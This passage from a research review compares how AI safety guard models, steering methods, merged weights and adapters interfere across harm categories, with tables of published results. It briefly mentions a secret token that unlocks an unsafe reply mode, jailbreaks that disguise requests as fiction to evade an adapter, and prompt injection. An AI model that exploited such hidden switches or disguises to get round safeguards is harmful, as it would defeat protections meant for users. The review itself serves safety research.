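| Agent safety | 94.37 / 80.64 | 94.86 / 81.58 | 93.62 / 83.12 |
| Cybersecurity | 83.68 / 80.62 | 83.33 / 81.39 | 83.66 / 81.37 |
| Physical harm | 78.63 / 73.12 | 80.77 / 78.21 | 80.29 / 78.34 |
| Social risks | 70.66 / 68.94 | 70.66 / 73.45 | 71.82 / 74.23 |
| Non-violent misconduct | 81.53 / 82.58 | 81.75 / 82.87 | 83.31 / 82.80 |

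This comes close to the test for negative transfer described at the start, because it compares training for one domain with training for all of them. The single guard did 10 to 14 points worse than the expert on agent safety at every size, and somewhat worse on cybersecurity and physical harm. It did better on social risks at four and eight billion parameters, which looks like positive transfer. Excluding agent safety, the experts lead by an average of 2.3 points at 0.6 billion parameters, 0.1 at four billion and 0.6 at eight billion.

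Most of the evidence for interference therefore comes from agent safety, where other explanations are possible. Agent safety accounts for only about 6% of the conversations with a single violation, so other categories may have dominated the single guard's updates. Weighting the loss might fix this imbalance. Many of the agent examples are also logs of a program's actions, which look nothing like ordinary chats. The agent expert has only one category to report, so it could score well just by recognising logs. If the domain scores leave out safe conversations, as the other category scores do, flagging harmless logs would not lower its score.

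*UniGuard* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) also provides some direct evidence that a small guard can learn to judge agent logs without getting much worse at ordinary moderation. It trained a Qwen3Guard model of 0.6 billion parameters on 1,000 safety cases. The training presented each case in several forms, including a prompt, a conversation and a log of an agent's actions, and taught the model to represent those forms similarly. The model's F1 rose by 56.57 points on a test of agent logs in an unfamiliar format, while its average F1 on six standard tests of prompts and responses fell by 0.35 points.

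If agent safety and ordinary moderation competed strongly for capacity in a model this small, the standard scores should have fallen further. The training data included ordinary prompts and responses, which probably helped preserve those scores, but a developer can easily include such examples when training a single guard.

### The router is also a single model

RouteGuard still depends on one model, the router, to recognise every kind of harm before any expert sees the conversation. With the same five experts, macro F1 rose from 67.76 to 70.99 as the router grew from 0.6 billion to eight billion parameters. Four simpler routers from earlier research reached only 48.55 to 58.96 with these experts. If different harms needed boundaries that one model couldn't learn together, the router should have had the same problem. However, its task is easier because it chooses among five domains instead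 of 15 categories.

Mo and colleagues also tested an ensemble of five guards that each covered all the categories and differed only in their random seed. A trained router selected which guards to use. This is a fairer comparison than comparing RouteGuard with a single guard, because the ensemble has as many parameters as RouteGuard. With a 0.6-billion-parameter router, an ensemble that used two guards at a time had a slightly higher macro F1 than RouteGuard. With a four-billion-parameter router, RouteGuard did better, because the ensemble gained little from the larger router.

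They take this as evidence that a capable router works best with specialised experts. That may be right, but the five all-category guards in the ensemble differed only in their random seed. There may be no consistent pattern in which of them is correct, so a larger router would have little more to learn. A majority vote of those five guards would better test whether specialisation itself helps.

### Unfamiliar sources and new threats

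RouteGuard's best result is on the two datasets that Mo and colleagues held out, ToxicChat and OpenAI's moderation set. With the eight-billion-parameter router, its micro F1 was 53.00, compared with 46.38 for Llama Guard 3, the best single guard in this test, and 23.08 for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. The 30-point gain over Qwen3Guard, a guard from the same family, is unlikely to be noise.

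It is less clear that the gain comes from removing interference. Two single guards of equal size, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, differed by 23 points, so what a guard learned before this training evidently matters a great deal. Llama Guard 3 scored 66.11 on F1 for unsafe conversations as a whole, and RouteGuard scored 66.33. The router may also generalise better because it learned five broad labels instead of 15 narrow ones. A version of RouteGuard built from Llama Guard would show how much of the gain depends on the starting model.

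Mo and colleagues also simulated the arrival of new threats by adding the five domains one at a time, starting with agent safety. They fine-tuned the single guards on each new domain. For RouteGuard, they trained a new expert, left the existing experts unchanged and updated the router on 20% of the data from all domains so far. The single guards got worse at naming categories as training went on, while RouteGuard kept more of its performance.

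This test measures catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learned behaviour while training on something new. A single guard that forgets fraud while learning about malware might have handled both well if it had trained on them together. The comparison also favoured RouteGuard, because its router saw old examples again and the single guards did not. Mo's team acknowledge that their method needs such examples. An obvious control would be to give the single guards the same 20%. This might close much of the gap, since retained examples restored many lost refusals in the experiments by Mushtaq and colleagues described earlier.

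The expansion test supports a practical argument for separate experts. Adding an expert doesn't change the existing ones, so only the router and the new expert need thorough testing.

### One classifier for many policies

O'Neill, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) found the opposite with small text classifiers in *Unified Multi-Task Learning & Model Fusion for Efficient Language Model Guardrailing*. They trained a separate classifier, TaskGuard, for each policy, using up to 5,000 examples. They also trained a single classifier, MultiTaskGuard, on a large collection of policies, then adapted it to each test with fewer than 1,000 examples. The table gives F1 scores for the versions trained on synthetic data. UniGuard, which is unrelated to the model from Pham's team, combines the weights of both kinds of classifier.

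| Test | TaskGuard | MultiTaskGuard | UniGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSet (prompt injection) | 80.11 | 91.67 | 91.60 |
| SafeGuard (prompt injection) | 92.73 | 96.50 | 97.01 |
| ToxicChat (toxicity) | 81.39 | 97.24 | 97.35 |
| SetFit (toxicity) | 90.04 | 98.09 | 99.16 |
| NVIDIA (content safety) | 81.65 | 86.46 | 86.80 |
| OpenAI moderation | 70.22 | 87.15 | 87.16 |
| BeaverTails | 77.78 | 76.23 | 76.24 |
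| Average | 81.99 | 90.48 | 90.76 |

(Prompt injection means hiding instructions in a model's input to take control of it.)

MultiTaskGuard scored higher than TaskGuard on six of the seven tests. TaskGuard led on BeaverTails, but not when the classifiers were trained on real data, where it scored 75.73 and MultiTaskGuard scored 75.89. On four other tests that the researchers wrote themselves, TaskGuard scored higher only on prompt injection, by 88.30 to 87.30. MultiTaskGuard averaged 88.54 on those four. The paper reports an average of 87.34 for TaskGuard, but TaskGuard's four scores average 86.16, so MultiTaskGuard's lead should be about 2.4 points instead of 1.2.

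These results don't suggest interference, but they don't prove that learning one policy helps with another. Before adapting MultiTaskGuard to the tests, O'Neill's team trained it on a million synthetic examples covering 251,000 policies. The TaskGuard models had no such training, so MultiTaskGuard may have scored higher because it saw far more relevant text. A fair control would give each TaskGuard a million extra examples about its own policy.

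Each of the million training examples also included a generated explanation of why the prompt was safe or unsafe, which reveals the correct label. The paper doesn't rule out that the test inputs had explanations too, which would make the scores much too high.

MultiTaskGuard is not quite a single guard either, because the researchers adapted it separately to each test. But they report that it did nearly as well without this adaptation, and that adapting only its final layer usually worked best. So one large shared model with a small component for each policy outperformed a collection of complete models.

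UniGuard's gains were small, at 0.28 points on the public tests and 0.98 on the others. On prompt injection it scored 88.62, higher than either of the other two. The single-policy classifiers may have learned something that MultiTaskGuard lacked. Some of the gain could also come from the search, which tried up to 50 combinations and kept the one that did best on validation data.

All the researchers worked at DynamoAI, which sells guardrails, so they had a commercial reason to show that one small classifier can replace many and to present their models as better than competitors' products. This motive matters more for their claims about other companies' guards than for the comparison between their own two designs, but it is another reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

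### Putting the policy in the input

MultiTaskGuard's input includes a description of the policy as well as the prompt. This may be as important as the extra data, because a model that reads the policy doesn't need one fixed boundary between safe and unsafe. For example, if an agent deletes emails without permission, one dataset might label the log "unsafe" because it breaks the rules for agents, while another might label it "safe" because it isn't hate speech. These labels would contradict each other for a conventional guard, whose input is only the text, but both are correct if the input also includes the policy being checked.

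Gradients for the two questions could still conflict because the parameters are shared. This approach removes only the conflict that arises when the input doesn't specify which question to answer.

Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, describe a guard built entirely around such questions. Shieldstral is a model from the French company Mistral with three billion parameters. It reads an instruction about how strict to be, a yes/no question and the content to check. If z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for the two answers, the safety score is

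s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)),

and it flags the content if s is above 0.5.

Many of its 54.1 million training examples repeat the same content with a different question. For instance, the correct answer for a message urging someone to set fire to a building while people sleep is "yes" when the question is about physical violence and "no" when it is about a neighbouring category. A guard can't get both right by detecting harm in general. These pairs train the category-specific part of the signal described in the earlier discussion of refusal directions.

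Calvi's team tested whether Shieldstral could apply unfamiliar policies, using 52 narrow categories that did not exactly match any training category. Shieldstral scored 91.3 F1, compared with 94.1 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard, which is almost seven times as large and reasons before it answers. On standard tests of text moderation, both averaged 84.9. One guard model can therefore learn to apply many policies, including some that its training data did not define.

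Learning finer distinctions slightly reduced performance. The table shows validation F1 scores for Aegis 2 (a standard moderation set) and for the new categories.

| Version of Shieldstral | Aegis 2 | New categories |
|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 88.5 | 61.1 |
| Public data and generated category pairs | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Merged version | 88.0 | 88.7 |

Adding the generated pairs raised F1 on the new categories by 23.3 points and lowered it on Aegis 2 by 1.4. Part of the gain came from flagging more content, since recall rose from 46.0 to 95.0 while precision fell from 90.8 to 75.9. On Aegis 2, both precision and recall fell slightly, so a change of threshold can't explain the loss.

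The merged version combines the weights of the other two with a little of a general chat model, and it recovers most of what the second version had lost on Aegis 2. One set of parameters can evidently do well on both tests, so the second version's drop seems to come from how the developers combined the data rather than from a basic incompatibility between the two goals.

*GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a much smaller model, with 0.3 billion parameters. The input lists the tasks and their possible labels, each preceded by a marker, followed by the text to check. The model processes all of this at once and computes a score for each label from its activations at that label's marker. One pass can therefore cover safety, refusal, 14 harm categories and 11 jailbreak methods, whereas Shieldstral handles one question at a time. GLiGuard averaged 87.7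 F1 on five tests of detecting harmful prompts, compared with 89.4 for the best guard in the comparison, which has seven billion parameters.

This shows that a very small model can handle many labels fairly well. It doesn't show whether the labels help or hinder each other, because the researchers didn't train a version on the basic safety task alone. They did test a rule that counts a prompt as unsafe if the model assigns it to any harm category, even when the model's safety verdict is "safe". F1 rose by 4.3 points on SimpleSafetyTests and 3.2 on HarmBench, two sets of clearly harmful prompts, but fell by 4.0 on OpenAI's moderation set. A stricter threshold could have the same effect, so the categories may not have made the model any more accurate at separating safe prompts from unsafe ones.

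GLiGuard's design would also let a developer write new labels into the input, but Zaratiana's team leave tests of other moderation schemes to future work. Shieldstral currently provides better evidence that this approach works on new policies.

### Uneven performance across domains

If one guard could not learn the boundaries for many harms, we would expect every general guard to have serious weak spots. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guards on more than 100,000 examples across eight domains, from social media to law. The examples are based on over 150 published safety policies. The table gives F1 scores for three of the guards in four of the domains.

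| Guard | Finance | Law | Code generation | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) | 49.6 | 44.2 | 13.8 | 81.6 |
| WildGuard (7 billion) | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 |
| Granite Guardian (3 billion) | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 |

Llama Guard 3 was good at cybersecurity but very poor at code generation. IBM's Granite Guardian, with fewer than half as many parameters, scored at least 63.8 in every domain. So one model can cover many harms without gaps as large as Llama Guard's, which more likely come from the choice of training data and policy. The guards' scores also varied by category within a domain. Under Instagram's rules, they averaged 0.715 F1 on hate speech and 0.273 on identity misrepresentation, which many safety policies don't treat as a category.

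Kang and colleagues also compared successive versions of Llama Guard and warn that covering new risks may displace coverage of old ones. Average F1 under Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 in the first version to 0.605 in the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. This might be interference, but the versions also differ in size, starting model and training data, and the drop is small compared with the gains.

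Their claim that smaller guards can beat larger ones should also be treated with caution. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3, with one billion parameters, averaged 0.485 F1, compared with 0.423 for the eight-billion-parameter version. But half of the test examples are unsafe, so random guessing would score about 0.5. The smaller version scored between 0.46 and 0.52 in every domain, which suggests that it was close to guessing.

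General guards can also look worse than specialised ones because of how researchers test them. In *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions*, Yang, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested image guards on either one policy or 11 at once. GPT-4o's F1 fell from 0.712 to 0.584 when all 11 policies were in its prompt. They had not trained GPT-4o for this task, so interference during training can't explain the drop. F1 also fell, from 0.585 to 0.485, for a system with a separate classification head for each policy. Checking many policies at once is harder than checking one, whether or not the policies share parameters.

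### Why the comparisons disagree

Each RouteGuard expert chose among at most five categories, while the single guard chose among all 15, so some of the experts' lead in domain scores may come from having an easier question to answer. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), a study of prompt classifiers, makes a broader criticism that published comparisons of guards tend to change the starting model, size, training data and output format all at once. This criticism applies to RouteGuard too.

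The RouteGuard and MultiTaskGuard experiments differ in most of these ways.

| | RouteGuard | MultiTaskGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Separate experts slightly better | Shared classifier much better |
| Required output | Which of 15 categories apply | Safe or unsafe under one policy |
| Where the policy is | Learned in training | Described in the input |
| Extra data for the winning design | None reported | One million examples |
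| Size of the winning design | Larger than the single guard | Smaller than the separate classifiers combined |

The two results may be compatible. RouteGuard was better at naming the harm category but almost no better at deciding whether a conversation was safe. MultiTaskGuard only had to decide between safe and unsafe, using a policy given in its input. Separate experts may therefore be more useful when a system has to respond differently to self-harm and fraud, or has to judge agent logs as well as chats. There is little evidence that splitting the guard is worth the extra complexity for a filter that only blocks harmful content.

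A better experiment would give a specialised guard and a general one the same policy for each category and ask both for a yes-or-no answer, using the controls for size, data and compute described at the start. The score would have to include harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones, which RouteGuard's category results leave out. If the general guard still did worse however the losses were weighted, that would be much stronger evidence that the objectives for different harms interfere with each other.

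## Can separately trained safety parts be combined without cancelling out?

Safety parts that were trained separately can still interfere when a developer combines them. Guard models are fairly easy to combine. RouteGuard, for example, can run two experts on the same conversation and list everything they flag. But a model that generates text or images produces a single output, so all its safeguards have to act on the same next word or the same image. A developer can add safeguards together while the model runs, merge separately trained models into one set of weights, or switch on only the part that a request needs. Adding and merging can weaken protection considerably. Switching has done better in published tests, but it depends on choosing the right part, and the main studies of it in language models did not switch between harm categories.

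### Adding safety directions in an image generator

*When Safety Collides* (Xiang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem mainly in Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. The model starts with random noise and removes some of it at each of 50 steps. At each step it predicts the noise in the image twice, once with the user's prompt and once without. The difference between the two predictions, called guidance, pushes the image towards the prompt. An earlier safeguard, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), makes a third prediction from a list of harmful keywords and pushes the image away from them. SLD requires no training, so a developer can cover another kind of harm by adding words to the list.

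Xiang and colleagues tested SLD with keywords from different harm categories, on 500 sexual prompts and 500 violent ones. The table gives the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful image.

| Guidance away from | Sexual prompts | Violent prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2 | 52.8 |
| Sexual content | 3.2 | 26.4 |
| Violence | 59.4 | 6.2 |
| Hate | 72.4 | 34.6 |
| Illegal activity | 64.6 | 18.6 |
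| Hate and sexual content | 5.8 | 20.4 |
| All seven categories | 48.8 | 13.6 |

On sexual prompts, guidance against sexual content alone nearly eliminated harmful images, but with guidance against all seven categories, almost half the images were still harmful. The all-category guidance worked far better on violent prompts, reducing the rate of harmful images from 52.8% to 13.6%, though guidance against violence alone reduced it to 6.2%. The network's weights were the same in every comparison, so the interference came from combining the guidance, not from training.

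Xiang and colleagues think that the safety directions for different harms partly oppose each other and cancel out, but some of the loss could happen without any opposition. If seven directions are equally long and all perpendicular, their average keeps only a seventh of each. SLD makes one prediction from the whole list of keywords instead of averaging seven vectors, but a long list could dilute each harm in a similar way. At least five of the list's 20 keywords are about violence (such as "blood", "weapons" and "brutality"), while only "sexual" and "nudity" are clearly about sexual content. This may be why all-category guidance works better on violent prompts. Adding hate to sexual content raised the rate only from 3.2% to 5.8%, which looks more like dilution than strong opposition.

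The rise from 67.2% to 72.4% under hate guidance is more striking because it suggests that steering away from one harm can steer towards another, but it amounts to 26 images out of 500. The supplement to *When Safety Collides* reports a similar rise with SAFREE, a safeguard that edits the prompt's representation, but not with a more detailed keyword list (67.4%) or in Stable Diffusion 3, where hate guidance changed the rate from 51.0% to 50.2%. The weakness of all-category guidance on sexual prompts was more consistent. In Stable Diffusion 3, it left 18.2% of images harmful, compared with 7.8% for guidance against sexual content alone.

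Xiang and colleagues avoid combining directions by choosing one category at each step. Their method computes the cosine between the guidance towards the user's prompt and the guidance towards each category's keywords, then steers away only from the category with the highest value. That category is the harm the prompt is pushing the image towards most strongly at that step, and it can change between steps.

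The method reduced harmful images from ordinary SLD's 25.2% to 9.8% on T2VSafetyBench, a set of harmful prompts, and by 2.5 to 5.9 percentage points on three other sets. Image quality on harmless captions hardly changed. However, the large gain on T2VSafetyBench depends partly on the keywords. When the researchers replaced them with synonyms, ordinary SLD's rate fell to 14.8% and the new method's rose to 10.6%, so the gap shrank from 15.4 points to 4.2. The new method also takes 10.3 seconds per image instead of 4.0, because it makes a separate prediction for each of the seven categories.

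Choosing the category once, before generation starts, was less reliable. When GPT-4o classified each prompt and SLD used the matching keywords, the rate was 12.3% on T2VSafetyBench. On another set it was 20.1%, worse than the 15.7% that SLD reached with all the keywords at once. Using the wrong category's keywords can evidently be worse than diluting the right ones with the rest.

### Steering language models

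Harm categories in language models may be easier to combine, since their refusal directions mostly agree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, researchers computed one direction from prompts pooled across all 11 kinds of refusal. Projecting it out weakened refusals in every category, so averaging had not cancelled what the categories shared. The test removed protection instead of adding it, and it doesn't show that pooled directions would improve every category equally.

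Vectors added to a model to steer other behaviours can interfere with refusal. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) compared such vectors with the refusal direction in six models. Jailbreaks tended to be less successful when the vector pointed along the refusal direction and more successful when it pointed against it. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) found that removing the part of each vector that lies along the refusal direction helped only a little in Qwen2.5-7B, partly because refusal depends on more than one direction.

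A direct test would add steering vectors for several harms at once and measure protection against each. Vectors for a single category of harm already exist. *SafeSteer* (2025) steers Llama-2-7B with one made for hate speech and offensive language.

### Merging weights

Merging combines models after training, without further training on the original data. Developers start from the same base model, fine-tune one copy for each goal, and record how each copy's parameters changed. This record is a task vector:

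τ = θ_tuned − θ_base,

where θ stands for all of a model's parameters. The merged model is θ_base + w₁τ₁ + w₂τ₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ that the developer chooses.

Suppose a model has two parameters. Training one copy on fraud changes them by (0.8, 0.4), and training another on self-harm changes them by (−0.6, 0.2). Averaging these gives a merged change of (0.1, 0.3). The changes to the first parameter nearly cancel, so if that parameter matters for both harms, the merged model may lose much of what each copy learned.

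TIES, a widely used merging method, tries to prevent this cancellation. It sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero, chooses a sign for each parameter (usually the one with the larger total change), and averages only the changes with that sign. If no change in the example is small enough to drop, the first parameter gets a positive sign because 0.8 is larger than 0.6, and the merged change is (0.8, 0.3). The merged model keeps the full fraud change to the first parameter and discards the self-harm change to it. TIES therefore favours whichever training run moved the parameters further.

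Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, found this kind of imbalance between two safety goals. They trained one copy of Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, to grade how harmful medical prompts are on a scale from 0 to 3. They trained another to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two with equal weights. DARE-TIES, in the last row, drops some changes at random before applying TIES.

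| Model | Correct grades (%) | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.3 | 28.7 | 92.9 |
| Trained to grade | 77.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8 | 88.0 | 73.8 |
| Plain average | 12.7 | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| TIES | 0.6 | 82.2 | 74.3 |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8 | 85.3 | 72.9 |

The merged models kept most of the refusals but lost nearly all the grading. Yet the two task vectors were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.011, so they did not point in opposite directions overall. The refusal vector was four to five times as long as the grading vector in every layer, and its sign prevailed in 73.5% of the sign conflicts.

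Unequal training data was part of the reason, since the refusal model had about 262,000 examples and the grading model about 9,000. But when Choudhary and colleagues retrained the refusal model on 9,000 examples, the models merged by plain averaging and TIES still gave at most 10.5% correct grades. The model merged by DARE-TIES reached 20.0% but refused only 29.2% of jailbreaks. The researchers suggest making the task vectors the same length before merging, which they had not yet tried.

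This is a harsher test than merging a fraud model with a self-harm model, because a grade and a refusal are different replies to the same sort of prompt. Fraud and self-harm models might merge more easily, since both are trained to refuse. Guessing among four grades would score about 25%, so the merged models probably often failed to give a grade. Choudhary and colleagues didn't train one model on both datasets, so it isn't clear whether merging caused the failure or a model this small would have struggled with both tasks anyway.

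### Is merging better than mixing the data?

Early evidence favoured merging. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) merged a model trained only on safety data with one trained only on general data, in six languages. They compared the result with a model trained on a mixture that was 15% safety data. The table gives their results for preference training. The first column shows how much each model reduced harmful replies relative to the base model, and the second shows how often a judge preferred its answers to the base model's on general tasks. SLERP averages two models along an arc between them instead of a straight line.

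| Model | Reduction in harmful replies (%) | General win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 15% safety data | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| SLERP merge | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES merge | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| Safety data only | 68.2 | 75.0 |

The SLERP merge beat the model trained on a mixture with 15% safety data on both measures. The model trained on safety data alone also beat it on both, and by a much larger margin on safety, so the 15% mixture was a weak baseline. Aakanksha and colleagues searched over several merging weights but tried no mixture between 15% and 100% safety data. When they used ordinary fine-tuning instead of preference training, the merged models from three of the four methods produced more harmful replies than the model trained on the mixture.

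They also trained a separate model for each language on a mix of safety and general data, then merged the models. This reduced harmful replies by up to 6.6% compared with training on all the languages at once. This experiment is closer to merging models trained on separate harm categories, because each model learned the same kind of task from different material.

A larger comparison the following year had more mixed results. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, tested three ways of mixing data against 12 existing merging methods and their own, RESM, for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. On Llama-3-8B, the best data mixture improved the average score by 10.2%, compared with 2.8% for plain addition of task vectors and 0.5% for TIES. RESM improved it by 15.0%. It breaks each layer's changes into their main directions, makes the directions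 from different models perpendicular, and gives less weight to changes that look like noise.

Most of RESM's gain on Llama came from refusing fewer harmless prompts. The merged model answered 69.3% of OR-Bench prompts, compared with 50.1% for the best mixture, but scored slightly lower on a test of harmful prompts (89.9 compared with 92.1). A more lenient threshold for refusal could have the same effect. The results on Mistral-7B are better evidence for merging, because RESM beat the best mixture on both tests, by 5.0 and 2.4 points, though it did slightly worse on honesty.

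None of these experiments merged separate harm categories. UniGuard, O'Neill's merged classifier from the previous section, comes closest, and it gained a little from combining classifiers for different policies. Much of the other work on merging and safety, such as *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024), aims to restore refusals that a model lost during ordinary fine-tuning.

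### Safety adapters

Developers can attach an adapter, such as the added weights that LoRA trains, to a model and later remove it. Adapters can interfere when merged, just as complete models can. *LoRI* (2025) merged adapters for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety, and found that direct merging particularly damaged programming and safety. Merging adapters designed to be nearly perpendicular to one another almost matched the results of using each one alone.

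*Enhancing AI Safety Through the Fusion of Low Rank Adapters* (2025) combined an adapter that had made a model harmful with one general safety adapter. This reduced harmful replies in all 11 categories tested, but the model also tended to refuse harmless requests that sounded harmful. A weight of 0.3 on the safety adapter gave a reasonable balance between reducing harmful replies and avoiding these refusals. But because one adapter covers every harm, a developer can't make the model stricter on fraud without also making it stricter on self-harm.

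Switching offers that kind of control. *DyME* (Liu, Zhang and Yuan, 2025) trains an adapter for each concept that an image generator might have to leave out. *Refusal Tokens* (Jain, Shrivastava et al., 2024) teaches one language model to mark each refusal with its reason, so a developer can adjust refusals for each reason separately. *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training* (Si, Sun et al., 2026) uses secret codes to switch a model between styles of reply and between national policies.

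| Study | What the switch controls | Several harm categories switched separately? | Compared with joint training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Zhang and Yuan | Objects and characters | No | Yes, with several jointly trained models |
| Jain and colleagues | Five reasons to refuse, one of them safety | No | Yes, with the same data but no markers |
| Si and colleagues | Three styles of reply and two national policies | No, though each policy covers many harms | Only with models trained on one policy |

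### One adapter per concept

Liu, Zhang and Yuan tested their adapters on ordinary concepts such as beavers and dolphins. When a prompt named two concepts to leave out, they switched on both adapters and averaged their predictions at each step. Without training to make the separate adapters compatible, this worked less well than joint training. At least one unwanted concept still appeared in 40% of the images, compared with 5.5% for the best jointly trained model.

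The researchers then added two penalties during training, one for pairs of adapters that changed the model's activations in similar directions and another based on comparing the adapters' weights. With both penalties, only 2% of images showed an unwanted concept. The activation penalty alone reduced the rate to 8.5%, while the weight penalty alone reduced it to 34.5%. Choudhary and colleagues also found that nearly perpendicular weights were not enough to prevent interference.

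The researchers had to train all the adapters together to apply these penalties. This removes some of the practical appeal of modular training, because an adapter added later might interfere with the existing ones unless the developer trains it against them.

The separate adapters also did less damage to other concepts. In a test with two concepts the model was supposed to keep, those concepts appeared in 70.5% of images, the same rate as in the original model, compared with 41.0% for the best jointly trained eraser. The separate adapters have this advantage because they are off when a prompt contains nothing to erase. But the experiment assumed that the system knew which concepts to erase for each prompt. A safety system would have to infer them from the request, and the user may be trying to hide them.

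Other image research suggests that separate adapters aren't always necessary. *TRACE* (2025) also found interference between adapters for similar concepts, and reduced it by training them together with an extra penalty. *Gaussian Core LoRA* (2026) uses one shared adapter to erase up to 50 people or artistic styles.

### Refusal tokens

Jain and colleagues used a single model with a separate control for each kind of refusal. They trained Llama-3-8B on ordinary conversations and about 10,000 refusals, with a marker at the start of every reply. One marker meant that the model would answer, and the other five meant that it would refuse, either because the request was unsafe or for one of the four non-safety reasons that Joad and colleagues also studied. The model gives each marker a probability before it writes anything else, so a developer can make it stricter about one kind of request by lowering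 the probability at which that marker triggers a refusal.

Training with the markers helped even before anyone adjusted them. On a test with 1,000 requests to refuse and 379 similar ones to answer, the F1 score for refusals rose from 0.918 without markers to 0.935 with the five category markers. Wrong refusals fell from 18.2% to 11.6%. A single marker for all refusals did about as well, with an F1 of 0.940, so the main benefit of separate markers is control. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 for the two weakest categories raised F1 to 0.946 and left wrong refusals almost unchanged, at 11.9%. The same threshold on the single marker raised wrong refusals to 22.8%. (The researchers chose the category thresholds using the test prompts, so 0.946 is probably a little optimistic.)

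Blocking one marker completely had little effect on refusals of the other kinds, except when the blocked marker was the one for requests that treat the model as a person. The model often refused those requests under another marker instead. A request for stock tips, for instance, could also count as unsafe or beyond the model's abilities. Harm categories overlap in the same way, so blocking a fraud marker might not stop a model from refusing a request that is also about privacy.

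Separate markers don't stop one kind of refusal from spreading to another during training. In a second experiment, Jain and colleagues trained a model to refuse questions about events too recent for it to know. Its refusals of ordinary trivia questions rose from about 0% to 15%. Adding an equal number of answerable questions about dated events prevented the increase, much as harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones reduced over-refusal in the studies described earlier.

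### Control-token co-training

Si and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on three replies to each risky prompt: a safe and helpful one, an unsafe one and a refusal. A random string in the system prompt selects which one the model gives. The researchers intend the unsafe mode for internal testing and keep its string secret, since anyone who found it could get harmful answers.

Their test with two policies is more relevant to interference. One model learned an American policy from English examples and a Chinese policy from Chinese examples, with a separate token for each policy. The scoring gives 2 points for a safe and useful reply, 1 for a refusal and 0 for an unsafe reply, then converts the total to a percentage. The two-policy model scored 97.45 in English and 95.13 in Chinese. Models trained on only one policy scored 97.55 in English and 95.03 in Chinese, so learning both policies changed each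 score by only 0.1 percentage points.

It is unclear how much the policy tokens contributed. When a random string replaced the correct token, the scores fell to 90.83 and 88.27, so the model depends on the tokens to some extent, but this doesn't show that they prevented interference between the policies. The researchers didn't train a model on the same mixture without the tokens, and the language of a prompt already reveals which policy applies. A harder test would use two policies in the same language that disagree about the same requests.

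### Setting the switch automatically

For harm categories, the system would have to set the switch itself, and language models seem to contain the necessary information. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) trained a simple linear classifier to identify ten harm categories from a model's activations at the end of a prompt. On average, it ranked a prompt from a given category above one from outside that category 93.7% of the time. With activations from the first layer, the figure was still 90.3%, so much of the information may be in the prompt's vocabulary. The classifier was given only harmful prompts, so it can identify the kind of harm but not whether a request is harmful.

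A system could also give each adapter a weight instead of choosing just one, which might suit a request that involves both fraud and privacy. *LoRA on the Go* (2025) weights adapters this way for ordinary language tasks, giving unrelated ones weights near zero, and reports little sign of harmful interference. Jailbreaks would be harder to handle, because an attacker who disguises a fraud request as fiction could stop the fraud adapter from switching on. A fair comparison with a jointly trained model would have to include such prompts and let the system choose its own adapters.

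## What happens as harm categories are added and models grow?

Safety policies tend to gain harm categories over time. In October 2025, OpenAI began reporting results for two new categories alongside 11 older ones. One covers conversations with signs of psychosis, mania or delusions, and the other unhealthy emotional reliance on the chatbot. A developer who adds a category can retrain one model on all the data, train the existing model on only the new data, or train a separate expert. No one seems to have compared all three as harm categories accumulate. RouteGuard's expansion test left out retraining on all the data, so much of the comparison must rely on studies of other tasks and on arithmetic.

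### Retraining on everything

Joint retraining limits forgetting because every old category stays in the training data. *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025) describes a version that restarts from the initial model each round and trains it on all the safety data gathered so far. The amount of training therefore grows faster than the dataset. If each category has 1,000 examples and the categories arrive one at a time, the developer trains on 1,000 examples, then 2,000, and so on. By the fifteenth category, the total is 120,000 examples, counting repeats, although the dataset has only 15,000.

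New categories may also start with few examples. In the GuardZoo data from Mo and colleagues, 2,259 conversations violate only the hate speech category, about 32 times as many as violate only the child abuse category. If the developer samples the small category more often, the model trains on the same few conversations repeatedly and may memorise them.

After each retraining, the developer has to recheck every harm category, because any score could have changed. Two OpenAI reports illustrate this. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an October update to GPT-5 Instant meant to improve replies to people in distress. *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) followed in November and tested five models on all 13 categories. The table gives some of the November scores, where 1 means no reply broke the policy.

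| Category | GPT-5 Instant, August | GPT-5 Instant, October | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5 Thinking | GPT-5.1 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health (new) | 0.251 | 0.944 | 0.883 | 0.466 | 0.684 |
| Emotional reliance (new) | 0.688 | 0.986 | 0.945 | 0.812 | 0.785 |
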